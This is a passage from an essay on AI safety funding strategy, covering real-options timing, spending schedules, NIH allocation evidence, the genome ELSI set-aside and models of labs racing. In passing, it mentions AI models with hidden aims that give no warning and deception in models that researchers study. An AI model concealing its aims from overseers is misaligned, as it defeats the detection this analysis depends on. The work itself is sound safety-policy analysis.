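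Gan also takes the lab's total compute as given, on the grounds that labs buy most of it years in advance. Anthropic's latest accounts make this less convincing. Rijo puts the company's third-quarter spending on compute under short-term commitments at $5 billion, about half of its compute bill of almost $10 billion.

A lab can therefore also get compute for safety research by renting more chips. At Anthropic's average third-quarter costs, raising safety compute from 5 to 14.77 per cent of the original total this way would have cost about $960 million for the quarter. The actual cost would probably have been higher, because short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts.

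A company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion could afford that, though the expense would have almost tripled its operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. The burden would fall at first on investors rather than on customers or capability researchers. But renting chips doesn't slow capability progress, so the lab wouldn't gain the extra time that makes capability research such an effective source of compute. If every lab rented more chips while they were scarce, the labs would bid up the price, and some of the money would buy no extra research.

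## Deciding when to spend under uncertainty

When a choice is hard to undo and better information is on its way, waiting or starting small can be better than either committing fully or doing nothing. A foundation that sets up a research institute can't get most of its money back, and a lab that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Renting extra chips for three months is much easier to reverse, because the lab can stop when the contract ends.

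Real-options valuation measures that difference. It treats the chance to invest later as an asset, much like a financial option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy a share later at a fixed price. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, summarizes the classic result from the 1980s and 1990s: a firm facing a sunk cost and an uncertain payoff should usually require more than a positive expected profit before it commits, because committing gives up the option to wait.

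### Starting small

Suppose a funder can spend 10 now on a small safety team, with costs and benefits measured in the same units. In a year the funder will learn whether a particular danger is high or low. The probability that it is high is 0.3. If it is high, an expansion costing 40 will yield 200 with the team in place, or 80 if the funder has to build from nothing. If it is low, the expansion will yield nothing.

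| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start small, and expand only if the danger is high | 0.3 × (200 − 40) − 10 | 38 |
| Wait, and build from nothing if the danger is high | 0.3 × (80 − 40) | 12 |
| Commit everything now | 0.3 × 200 − 10 − 40 | 10 |

Starting small beats waiting by 26 in expected value because the team costs only 10 and adds 120 to the yield of an expansion that has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead. It beats committing everything by 28 because the funder keeps the 40 in the 70 per cent of cases where the expansion is unnecessary.

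| Chance that the danger is high | Start small | Wait | Commit everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2 | 2 | −40 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | −30 |
| 30% | 38 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 134 | 36 | 130 |
| 100% | 150 | 40 | 150 |

Waiting is the best plan if the chance of danger is below 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. Above that, starting small is best. Committing everything is better than waiting above about 31 per cent, but it only matches starting small when the danger is certain. This is partly because expanding a year sooner earns no reward in the example. If an immediate expansion yielded 240 instead of 200, committing everything would be best above 50 per cent.

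The example also assumes that the news will be clear. If a warning appears in only half of the cases where the danger is high, starting small is worth 14. If warnings appear in fewer than about 42 per cent of those cases, the absence of a warning is such weak evidence of low danger that the funder should expand anyway, and starting small is worth no more than committing at once. Some AI dangers may be like this, since a model with hidden aims gives no warning.

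More uncertainty makes flexible plans more attractive. If the chance of high danger were 0.15 but both yields were twice as large, committing everything would still be worth 10, while starting small would rise from 38 to 44 and waiting from 12 to 18. Tewari, an investor who writes about companies adopting AI, proves a general version of this for firms that can deploy a system, pilot it or wait. He also shows that a pilot beats waiting only if the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. A safety funder should therefore ask whether a small grant pays for something a later expansion would need, such as people who can supervise newcomers.

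### Delaying what cannot be undone

The same reasoning favours delaying irreversible capability steps. Suppose a lab is considering letting AI systems run its research with little supervision. There is an 80 per cent chance that this is safe and brings a gain of 100, and a 20 per cent chance that it causes a loss of 300. Going ahead now has an expected value of 20, which is better than never doing so. If a year of tests would show which case holds, and the delay reduced the gain to 90, waiting would have an expected value of 0.8 × 90, or 72. With these payoffs, the lab should go ahead at once only if the chance of harm is below about 3 per cent.

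If the year of tests taught the lab nothing, waiting would only lower the value of the step from 20 to 12. Delay can also increase risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses much the same takeoff scenario as the work on where safety compute should come from. In that scenario, holding capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends longer running each dangerous model.

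Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that a safe and very capable AI might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a year of alignment work lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, while natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year. Engineered viruses and other new technologies are a more serious objection to delay, and the case for it is much weaker for anyone who thinks they add more than one point a year.

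The harder a step is to reverse, the stronger the case for delaying it. A lab can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. It can also run a trial with a fixed end date before it reorganises its research around AI agents. Such precautions weaken the case for delay because the lab can still stop.

### How fast to spend a fund

A philanthropist with an endowment has to decide when to start spending and how fast. Money saved for a year earns a return, but it can't pay for safety research if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks) arrives first. Suppose that each year, if AGI hasn't yet arrived, the chance that it will is the same. If there is an even chance of AGI within 10 years, the yearly chance is 6.7 per cent, and a 5 per cent return doesn't make up for that risk. If there is an even chance within 30 years, the yearly chance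 is 2.3 per cent, and saving is better.

This simple test leaves out diminishing returns, which are a reason to spread spending over several years. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, include them in a model published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. Each year,

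change in money = interest − spending on research − spending on influence

In Cook and Corlouer's model, new research grows with yearly spending raised to the power 0.3, so spreading a sum evenly over five years produces about three times as much research as spending it all in one year. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year as it goes out of date, and influence fades much faster. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the next ones a lot, and the last ones little again. Cook and Corlouer look for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates.

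They conclude that funders should have been spending at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases 35 per cent, but were spending at most 3 per cent. For the years to 2030, the best rate was roughly 25 to 35 per cent if the median arrival date was 2030, and 5 to 15 per cent if it was 2050. If safety problems were harder, it was best to spend faster when time was short but slower when it was long, because a patient funder could then save enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

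The best schedule was only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just the interest. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder's money grew by 20 per cent a year at first, so spending the interest already meant spending fast, and the small difference is not an argument for thrift.

The exact rates deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits to spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". In the model, the funder can't delay AGI, and research paid for by others counts for little. The model also gives leftover money no value, so a funder with other good causes to support should spend more slowly than these rates.

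The starting capital was also wrong within weeks. Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth of effective altruist donors at $32.3 billion and assumed that roughly 15 per cent of it would go to AI risk. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22 and slows the recommended rate of spending. But the collapse is also a reason to spend faster, since a fortune held in one risky company can disappear before anybody spends it.

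A reserve can still be valuable. If a clear warning came six months before AGI and the funder could spend a tenth of the money in that time, the measure of success would rise by 36 per cent. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money spent, it would rise by 56 per cent. But there must be organisations able to use the money, and *We need unhobbled donors* points out that they need years to build a track record and earn the trust of labs and policymakers. A reserve therefore works best alongside early spending on teams, as in the plan to start small.

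Funders in 2026 also expect much more money to arrive soon. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* cites an estimate of about $50 billion a year, for all causes, from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders and employees. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman imagines a charity that gets $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9 per cent of its funding this year but only 1 per cent next year. On the logarithmic curve, the early gift achieves about nine times as much. Kaufman adds that Anthropic could fail or its share sale could take a long time, and a charity that had expanded too eagerly would then have to lay people off. An early gift is safer if it pays for something useful even without the later money.

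### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The worked example assumes that news about the danger arrives next year whatever anyone does. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption about a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some industries can't switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one is ever to happen, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

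In their example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that have switched to the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

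In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly only if the harm it could cause is large. They assume that this harm grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years' delay matters less. Where the harm is smaller than an industry's output from the new technology, faster growth speeds up adoption.

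For AI, the weak point is the assumption that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans (2024) also studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, but assumes that people learn about the harms by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both as it scales up a technology and as time passes, and that can never scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it takes more risk than society would want, perhaps because it keeps the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

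Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator can do well with a speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Society then does at least as well as if the regulator had steered the technology directly, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. If even a risk-loving firm goes slower than the limit, it must have a good reason to keep its options open, and a more cautious society gains from that too. A speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

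The proof doesn't determine how high to set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from scaling without it causing significant harm. That is useful evidence about how much people can learn from scaling, but a harmless outcome doesn't show that caution was a mistake. In the worked example, founding the team is the right decision even though the danger turns out to be low 70 per cent of the time.

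If safety research can make a harmful technology safe, and this is easier while the technology is still small, scaling slowly gives researchers time to finish the work. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds in this case. Safety research also affects how much people learn from using the technology. A year without observed harm is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed harm, so a lab that spends little on testing and monitoring learns less from the same year of use.

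### Early work or later work with stronger models

Some early safety research will go to waste. Researchers may study a kind of AI system that nobody ends up building. McAleese expects safety research to become more relevant as researchers become more certain which methods will produce the first dangerous systems. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. Later researchers will also have better AI assistants and more realistic examples of deception to study.

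But early results protect every later model. To weigh these effects, Gan takes the same 18-month takeoff, with its 75 per cent risk, and asks when a lab should take a single 12-month pause in capability research and give the compute to safety. The table shows how the answer changes if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and if half of what researchers know at the start no longer applies by then.

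| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the lab pauses at once, percentage points | Fall in risk at the best month, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if stronger models speed up the research and early knowledge fades. Even when both happen, pausing at once gives up only about three points. Pausing too late is worse. If productivity stays the same and knowledge lasts, a pause that begins after month 16.7 adds risk, because the lab is already running a dangerous model and little of the takeoff is left to protect. These results depend on the assumed numbers, and a much larger rise in productivity or a faster loss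 of knowledge could favour a later pause.

How much stronger models help safety research also depends on how long researchers have to use them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A lab that plans to do its safety work later, with better models, should therefore slow development once it has them.

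Delay harms some kinds of work more than others. A lab can use AI agents to expand well-defined experiments quickly once it has the right model to study. But training a supervisor takes years, and researchers need time to find out whether a new test catches deception. It therefore makes sense to spend early on people and on ways to check results, and to keep some money and compute for experiments that need stronger models.

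### Why option-pricing formulas don't work here

A safety funder deciding when to spend has to supply its own probabilities, and the answer is only as reliable as they are. A bank pricing an option on a share doesn't need an opinion on whether the share will rise, because it can find a mix of shares and cash that would pay the same amount in every case. No such mix exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Shares in AI companies might climb until the day it happened, and nobody could collect on a bet that paid out after extinction. In the worked example, starting small is worth 38 to someone who puts the chance of high danger at 30 per cent, and −2 to someone who puts it at 5 per cent.

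The standard formulas also assume that the option's owner doesn't affect the share price, but a safety team changes both what the funder knows and how dangerous the technology is. Suppose only the team can find out whether the danger is high. A funder who waits then learns nothing, and expanding next year would cost 40 for an expected yield of 24, so the funder should not expand. Waiting is now worth 0 instead of 12, while starting small is still worth 38. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies real-options ideas to a race between developers. In its model, time spent on safety research can improve the expected outcome, but the paper leaves the value of waiting to future work.

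The most serious problem is that a catastrophe could happen before anyone uses the option. Someone who buys a financial option can lose only what they paid for it. Management researchers Adner and Levinthal, whom Tewari cites, argue that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the possible loss is limited and a real choice remains for later. Suppose that when the danger is high, there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe before next year's news arrives, and that committing everything now would halve it. Committing everything is then better than starting small if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed about 3,700, which is less than 19 times the 200 that the expansion yields. Extinction would surely be a greater loss than that. A funder who thinks a catastrophe could come this soon, and that money spent now could prevent it, shouldn't hold back most of the budget while waiting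 for news.

For the same reason, a lab can't treat every small trial of a new capability as a cheap pilot. The safety team can lose at most the 10 it spends on its pilot, but a lab that trains a stronger model to find out whether it is dangerous could lose far more than the cost of training. Control research can limit that loss, but only if the lab does it before the trial.

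## What public science budgets show about setting and moving shares

Governments have divided research money between fields for decades, and economists have studied the results. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of which focus on one disease or one part of the body. Congress sets a budget for each, so it can directly raise the share that goes to cancer research, for example.

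### Does the money follow the need?

Researchers usually measure the need for research on a disease by its burden, the years of healthy life people lose to it through early death or disability. In 1996, burden explained 39 per cent of the variation in NIH funding across 29 common conditions. Two years later the Institute of Medicine, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended that the NIH give burden more weight. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison for 2006 and found that burden explained only 33 per cent. With so few conditions, the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the advice worked.

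*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that, across 46 diseases, burden explained 29 per cent of the variation in 2019 funding, while 2008 funding explained 88 per cent. Burdens also change slowly, so some of this persistence is reasonable. Comparing changes is a better test, and changes in funding were barely related to changes in burden, with a correlation of only 0.08. The table gives examples from the same data.

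| Disease | Change in share of US burden, 2008–2019 | Change in NIH funding after inflation | NIH dollars per healthy year lost, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | −40% | −19% | 7,300 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | +4% | +352% | 1,180 |
| Drug use disorders | +58% | +25% | 265 |
| Lung cancer | −7% | +93% | 100 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | +4% | +16% | 22 |

For each healthy year lost, HIV/AIDS received over 300 times as much funding as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes. Part of that gap is defensible. *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) points out that HIV's burden in America is low partly because earlier research produced effective drugs, and that those drugs also led to treatments for hepatitis C. A low burden can be a result of research, so it isn't always a reason to cut funding.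 In the same way, a lab whose monitors stopped every serious incident could wrongly conclude that it needed less safety research.

Carter and Gevorkian found a much weaker link than the other two studies. With HIV/AIDS left out, disease burden explained an average of 13 per cent of the variation in funding between 26 diseases in the years they examined from 1994 to 2019. This is largely because the other studies took logarithms, which compare diseases in proportional terms, while Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages, which gave a few heavily funded diseases much more influence on the result.

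Even on the more favourable measure, funding responds weakly to burden. In the 2019 data, a disease with ten times the burden of another typically gets about 3.5 times as much money. If research were equally productive in every disease, it should get ten times as much under logarithmic returns and a hundred times as much under square-root returns. But burden measures what a cure would be worth, not how much the next dollar would help to find one. Defenders of the NIH usually say that its funding follows scientific opportunity. Ballreich and colleagues find it hard to believe that the best opportunities stayed in the same diseases for 11 years. They think a more likely reason for the stable funding is that scientists who have spent their careers on a disease argue for keeping its money.

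Outside pressure also affects how funding is divided. When Gillum and colleagues added the income of each disease's charities to their analysis, the share of variation in funding that it explained rose from 33 to 41 per cent. People at risk from a future AI catastrophe have no comparable patients' groups, because nobody yet knows who the victims would be.

Congress can move a share quickly when it sets aside money for a topic. Dementia research rose from 1.4 per cent of the NIH budget in 2008 to 6.1 per cent in 2019, mostly because of a political decision to spend more on Alzheimer's. But according to Carter and Gevorkian, some researchers then mentioned Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. The rise in the measured share therefore overstates how much the research changed, and AI researchers could relabel their projects as safety work just as easily.

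### What extra money buys

The effect of public research money is hard to measure because governments and companies both favour promising areas. After the cancer drug Gleevec succeeded, for example, both may have spent more on the kind of cell biology behind it. The number of patents in that area would then have risen along with public funding, even if the public money had achieved nothing.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got round this problem by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. Specialist committees score applications within each scientific field. Each disease institute then combines the committees' rankings into one list and funds applications from the top until its money runs out. Luck largely determines which applications near the cut-off get funded.

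Suppose five applications on cell signalling in cancer fall close to the funding cut-off, each for $2 million. On average, half of that money, $5 million, would be awarded. If three applications are funded, the area gets $1 million more than average, and if only two are, it gets $1 million less. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these differences using the 25 applications on each side of every cut-off, then compared how many patents companies later obtained in the areas that got more and the areas that got less. The data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012.

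An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more private patents, or one for every two or three grants, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five. Without the windfall method, the same data give a more precise estimate of 3.6, but with less protection against bias from promising areas attracting everyone's money. The simple ratio of related patents to NIH spending, 6.1 per $10 million, is misleading, partly because companies would have obtained many of those patents anyway.

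The count includes related patents that don't cite any NIH-funded work. The total would not have risen if public grants had only replaced research that companies would have paid for themselves, so the results are some evidence that governments can add to private research. One rough calculation puts the return at $2.34 in drug sales per dollar of funding, though sales are a poor measure of what patients gain.

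More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Such spillovers are almost always beneficial in medicine, but AI research that turns out to be useful outside its intended field may speed up capabilities. A funder who looked only at the intended field could therefore miss a harm as well as a benefit.

The benefits also took a long time to appear. Within ten years, only a fifth of NIH grants made between 1980 and 1985 had produced research that a patent cited. For grants from the early 1990s, the figure was on track to reach almost two-fifths. AI research moves much faster than drug development, but a new grant programme is still unlikely to show its full value within a year or two.

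### Paying scientists to change topic

More money for a topic achieves little if nobody wants to work on it. Most NIH applicants choose their own topics, but the agency sometimes invites proposals on a neglected topic and reserves money for the winners. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much funding it takes to get a scientist to change topics.

Myers measured how closely each invitation matched the wording of scientists' earlier papers, then used who applied to estimate how much scientists cared about staying close to their previous work, the money on offer and the likely competition. Moving one standard deviation further from their earlier work mattered to them as much as a fourfold difference in expected funding. In an early version of the paper, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the estimated price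 of such a move was an extra $1 million a year.

The move between topics is smaller than it sounds. In an example in the Myers appendix, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, and a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an easy next project. A funder would have to offer about four times as much money to make a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV equally attractive.

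Whether scientists apply for funding depends most on whether their work is already very close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the closest 1 per cent of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile. A safety funder will therefore get more applicants by approaching people in neighbouring fields than by advertising a large prize to everyone. For example, a computer security researcher is much closer to control research than someone who designs faster chips, because security and control both involve looking for ways past a defence.

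An applicant's expected funding depends on the chance of winning as well as the size of the grant. If a fifth of applicants usually win, raising that to four-fifths increases expected funding as much as making each grant four times as large. A funder could raise the success rate by inviting only a few well-matched researchers to apply, which also spares the others the work of applying.

Targeted grants may be worth their high cost, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued them were more productive, possibly by enough to more than cover the added expense. But Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, reports from the early version of Myers's paper that many winners returned to their old subjects once the grant ended. Safety's share of AI research could likewise fall again if it depends on short grants.

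Hill, Yin and colleagues give another reason to recruit from nearby fields. Across millions of papers and patents, they found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. This is a correlation, and some people may have moved because their old research was already going badly. It still fits Myers's finding that the people who answered the NIH's invitations were mostly those who didn't have to move far.

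Changing research topics may be cheaper in AI than in medicine. A biologist may need new equipment, and a single piece can cost over $100,000, while an AI researcher can often use the same chips and code for safety as for capabilities. But AI researchers who switch to safety will usually still need time to learn which problems matter.

### Doubling a budget in five years

Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, raising it by almost 15 per cent a year. The economist Jaffe writes in *Double research funding?* that the natural response was to train more scientists, expand labs and build new ones. Congress and the Bush administration then nearly froze the budget, and its real value fell. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that the doubling produced no dramatic increase in high-quality research and made some existing problems worse, especially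 for younger researchers.

A freeze after fast growth hurts new applicants even if the budget never falls. Suppose an agency pays for each grant in equal parts over four years, and its budget has been growing by 15 per cent a year. When growth stops, it still has to pay for the grants it made in the past three years. The only money left for new grants comes from those made four years ago, which have now ended and were funded when the budget was much smaller. The number of new grants therefore falls by 34 per cent in one year. If applications rise by 10 per cent at the same time, a success rate of 30 per cent drops to 18 per cent.

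If the budget had been growing by 5 per cent a year, the same freeze would cut new grants by only 14 per cent, but the budget would take about 14 years to double.

In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the earlier doubling at a time when the government was considering another, for physics and related fields. They found that the rapid rise in spending and the slowdown after it caused "substantial adjustment problems" in the market for researchers. According to a summary by SSTI, they consider steady long-term increases much more effective than rapid ones.

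The evidence comes from one episode, and there is no similar agency with a slow-growing budget to compare it with. Young scientists' difficulties also have causes older than the doubling, which can't explain all of them. In Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants*, a former head of the NIH's external grants says that the agency once funded 60 per cent of applications and now funds 10 per cent, and that researchers don't get their first independent award until their mid-40s.

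For AI safety, fast growth may still be right. If dangerous AI could arrive within five years, taking 14 years to double the field is a worse mistake than leaving some researchers short of grants later. But funding could freeze suddenly, because much safety philanthropy depends on the value of AI companies. A funder can reduce the harm by setting aside the full cost of each grant when it makes the award, so that a later freeze doesn't reduce the number of new grants. In the example with 15 per cent growth, the agency would then make 18 per cent fewer new grants each year while the budget is growing than it otherwise could.

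Freeman and Van Reenen also argue for giving more of the money to young researchers. Researchers learn from the work a grant funds as well as producing results, and young ones have more years left to use what they learn. That argument is weaker for AI safety if most of the danger comes soon, because a 30-year career is then worth less to the funder than a supervisor who can help now.

### A fixed share for ethics

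The closest precedent for an AI safety set-aside comes from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003. Its American funders reserved part of their budgets for research on the work's ethical, legal and social implications, through a programme called ELSI. James Watson, who first led the NIH's part of the project, promised about 3 per cent. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH to spend at least 5 per cent of its genome budget on this research.

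The programme paid lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists to study questions the sequencing would raise. They asked who should see a person's genetic test results, whether insurers and employers could use them, and what a patient needs to know before agreeing to a test. It also funded conferences and teaching materials.

The minimum worked well to protect funding for ELSI, which rose with the genome budget and supported a field that would hardly have existed otherwise. It was much less successful at influencing the science. Most of the money went to university researchers who had no authority over the sequencing centres. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee complained that the programme had no proper way to turn research into policy. Congress did ban genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers in 2008, after years of ELSI research on the subject, but nobody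 can say how much the research contributed.

In the ELSI programme's defence, it didn't need to change how scientists read DNA. The main dangers came from what other people might do with the results, which laws could address. Much AI safety research, by contrast, has to change how a lab trains or runs its models. If a lab gave 5 per cent of its budget to outside scholars who never saw an unreleased model, the money would probably affect its products even less than ELSI affected sequencing. A safety team's access to models and its power to delay a release may therefore matter as much as its share of the budget.

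The 5 per cent itself is a poor guide to the right share for AI, even though it is close to the 6 per cent of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety. A mistake in genetic privacy can do lasting harm to many people, but it can't cause human extinction.

### Public money in a private field

Government programmes for AI safety are small compared with spending at the labs. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. That year the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for research on safe learning systems, some of it from Open Philanthropy. In 2024 Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and in 2025 the British institute started an alignment research fund with £15 million. Anthropic spends roughly $1 billion a year on compute for safety research, so the American programme's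 budget would pay for about one week of it.

The NIH paid for 28 per cent of American medical research in 2008, according to Azoulay and colleagues, so a change in its priorities could shift the balance of the whole field. No government science agency pays for anywhere near that share of frontier AI research, so if one doubled its safety grants, the overall safety share would hardly change. Public money can still pay for work that labs have little reason to fund, such as independent tests of their models or training for people who will publish what they find. To change how labs divide their own research between safety and other work, a government would need to regulate them or attach conditions to something they want.

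Pay makes the difference in scale worse. A university can't match what a frontier lab offers a good researcher, so a public grant that would attract a biologist may not attract an AI engineer. The problem is much smaller inside a lab, where a manager can move a capability researcher to safety without cutting their salary or taking away their chips, as long as the researcher is willing and somebody can supervise them.

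The NIH needed years to expand its labs, but a frontier lab could triple its safety team's compute in a week. Under the formula Tadepalli uses for capability research, though, the team's output would rise by only about 64 per cent if its staff stayed the same. A lab that wants the full benefit has to start hiring and training well before it adds the compute. It can also avoid the kind of damage that followed the NIH freeze by keeping those people when compute gets scarce.

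The largest difference between disease research and AI safety is how well anyone can measure the need. The NIH has detailed figures for deaths and disability, yet its spending still follows past budgets more closely than present burdens. For AI catastrophe there are only estimates, and they differ enormously. Without a measured burden to cite, a badly chosen safety share may be even harder to correct than a badly chosen disease budget. Anyone who chooses a share should therefore set a date to reconsider it and decide in advance what evidence would raise or lower it.

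## Setting a share while rivals race

A lab that moves compute from capability research to safety research falls behind its rivals or loses some of its lead. It bears that loss alone, but the catastrophe it helps to prevent would hurt everyone. A lab that considers only its own gains will therefore choose a lower safety share than a planner who considers everyone's gains.

### A two-lab example

This example uses the earlier formula, in which a catastrophe cancels the benefits of capability research, with α = 1/2, k = 5 and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe if nobody does safety research. Two labs now split the research budget equally and compete for one prize. The prize is worth 100 if both labs do only capability research, and it shrinks as they do less. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the two labs' capability research. Each lab's models cause half of the hazard, and its safety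 research reduces only that half. The winner gets the whole prize unless there is a catastrophe, in which case neither lab gets anything.

If both labs give 42 per cent to safety, the prize is worth about 76 and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 84 per cent. Each lab has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.5 × 0.84 × 76, or about 32.

| Lab A's safety share | Lab B's safety share | Risk of catastrophe | A expects | B expects |
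|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 16% | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| 25% | 42% | 25% | 34.6 | 26.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 29.1 | 29.1 |

When A alone cuts its share to 25 per cent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 56 per cent, so it gains 2.5 while B loses 5.3. B then does better by cutting its share too, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up worse off than if neither had cut.

If n equal labs can choose any share, they settle where

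k × H₀ × e^(−ks) = (α + n − 1) / (1 − s)

With one lab, this is the earlier condition for a single budget. Each extra rival adds 1 to the numerator on the right-hand side, because slowing down also reduces a lab's chance of winning when it has rivals.

| Number of labs | Safety share, 75 per cent initial risk | Remaining risk | Safety share, 25 per cent initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or several acting together | 42% | 16% | 17% |
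| 2 | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 17% | 45% | 0% |
| 5 | 7% | 62% | 0% |

Even the 42 per cent share is best only for the labs. Everyone else stands to lose what they already have. If what they have is worth nine times the most that capability research could add, as in the earlier example, the best share is 81 per cent.

Labs race because they want the prize and because they bear only part of the hazard they add. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two causes. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of the gap if it is 25 per cent. Part of this effect overlaps with the other cause, and averaging over both orders of removal lowers the contest's contribution to 65 and 44 per cent respectively. A policy that only made labs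 pay for harm would therefore leave much of the gap in place.

### Close rivals and better information

The best-known race model is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each team's score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the runner-up has 0.8, both teams know this, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the runner-up could win with a safety level above zero. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If each team instead thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, the leader would choose 0.4 and the risk would fall to 60 per cent.

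Adding teams raises the danger by narrowing the capability gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and the teams are bitter enemies, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

More information can raise the danger too, since a leader who knows how far ahead it is can give up exactly as much safety as it takes to win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) traces this result to the model's assumption that a tiny advantage turns certain defeat into certain victory. In a real race, luck matters, so a slightly slower lab still has nearly the same chance of winning. This makes the result about information fragile. The result about the number of competitors is more robust because it also appears in models without this assumption, including the two-lab example.

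### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when there are few firms, but above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

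*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with simple algebra. Suppose a launch costs 10 and has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. A safe launch earns 100, and a catastrophe costs each lab 200.

- Launch first: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30
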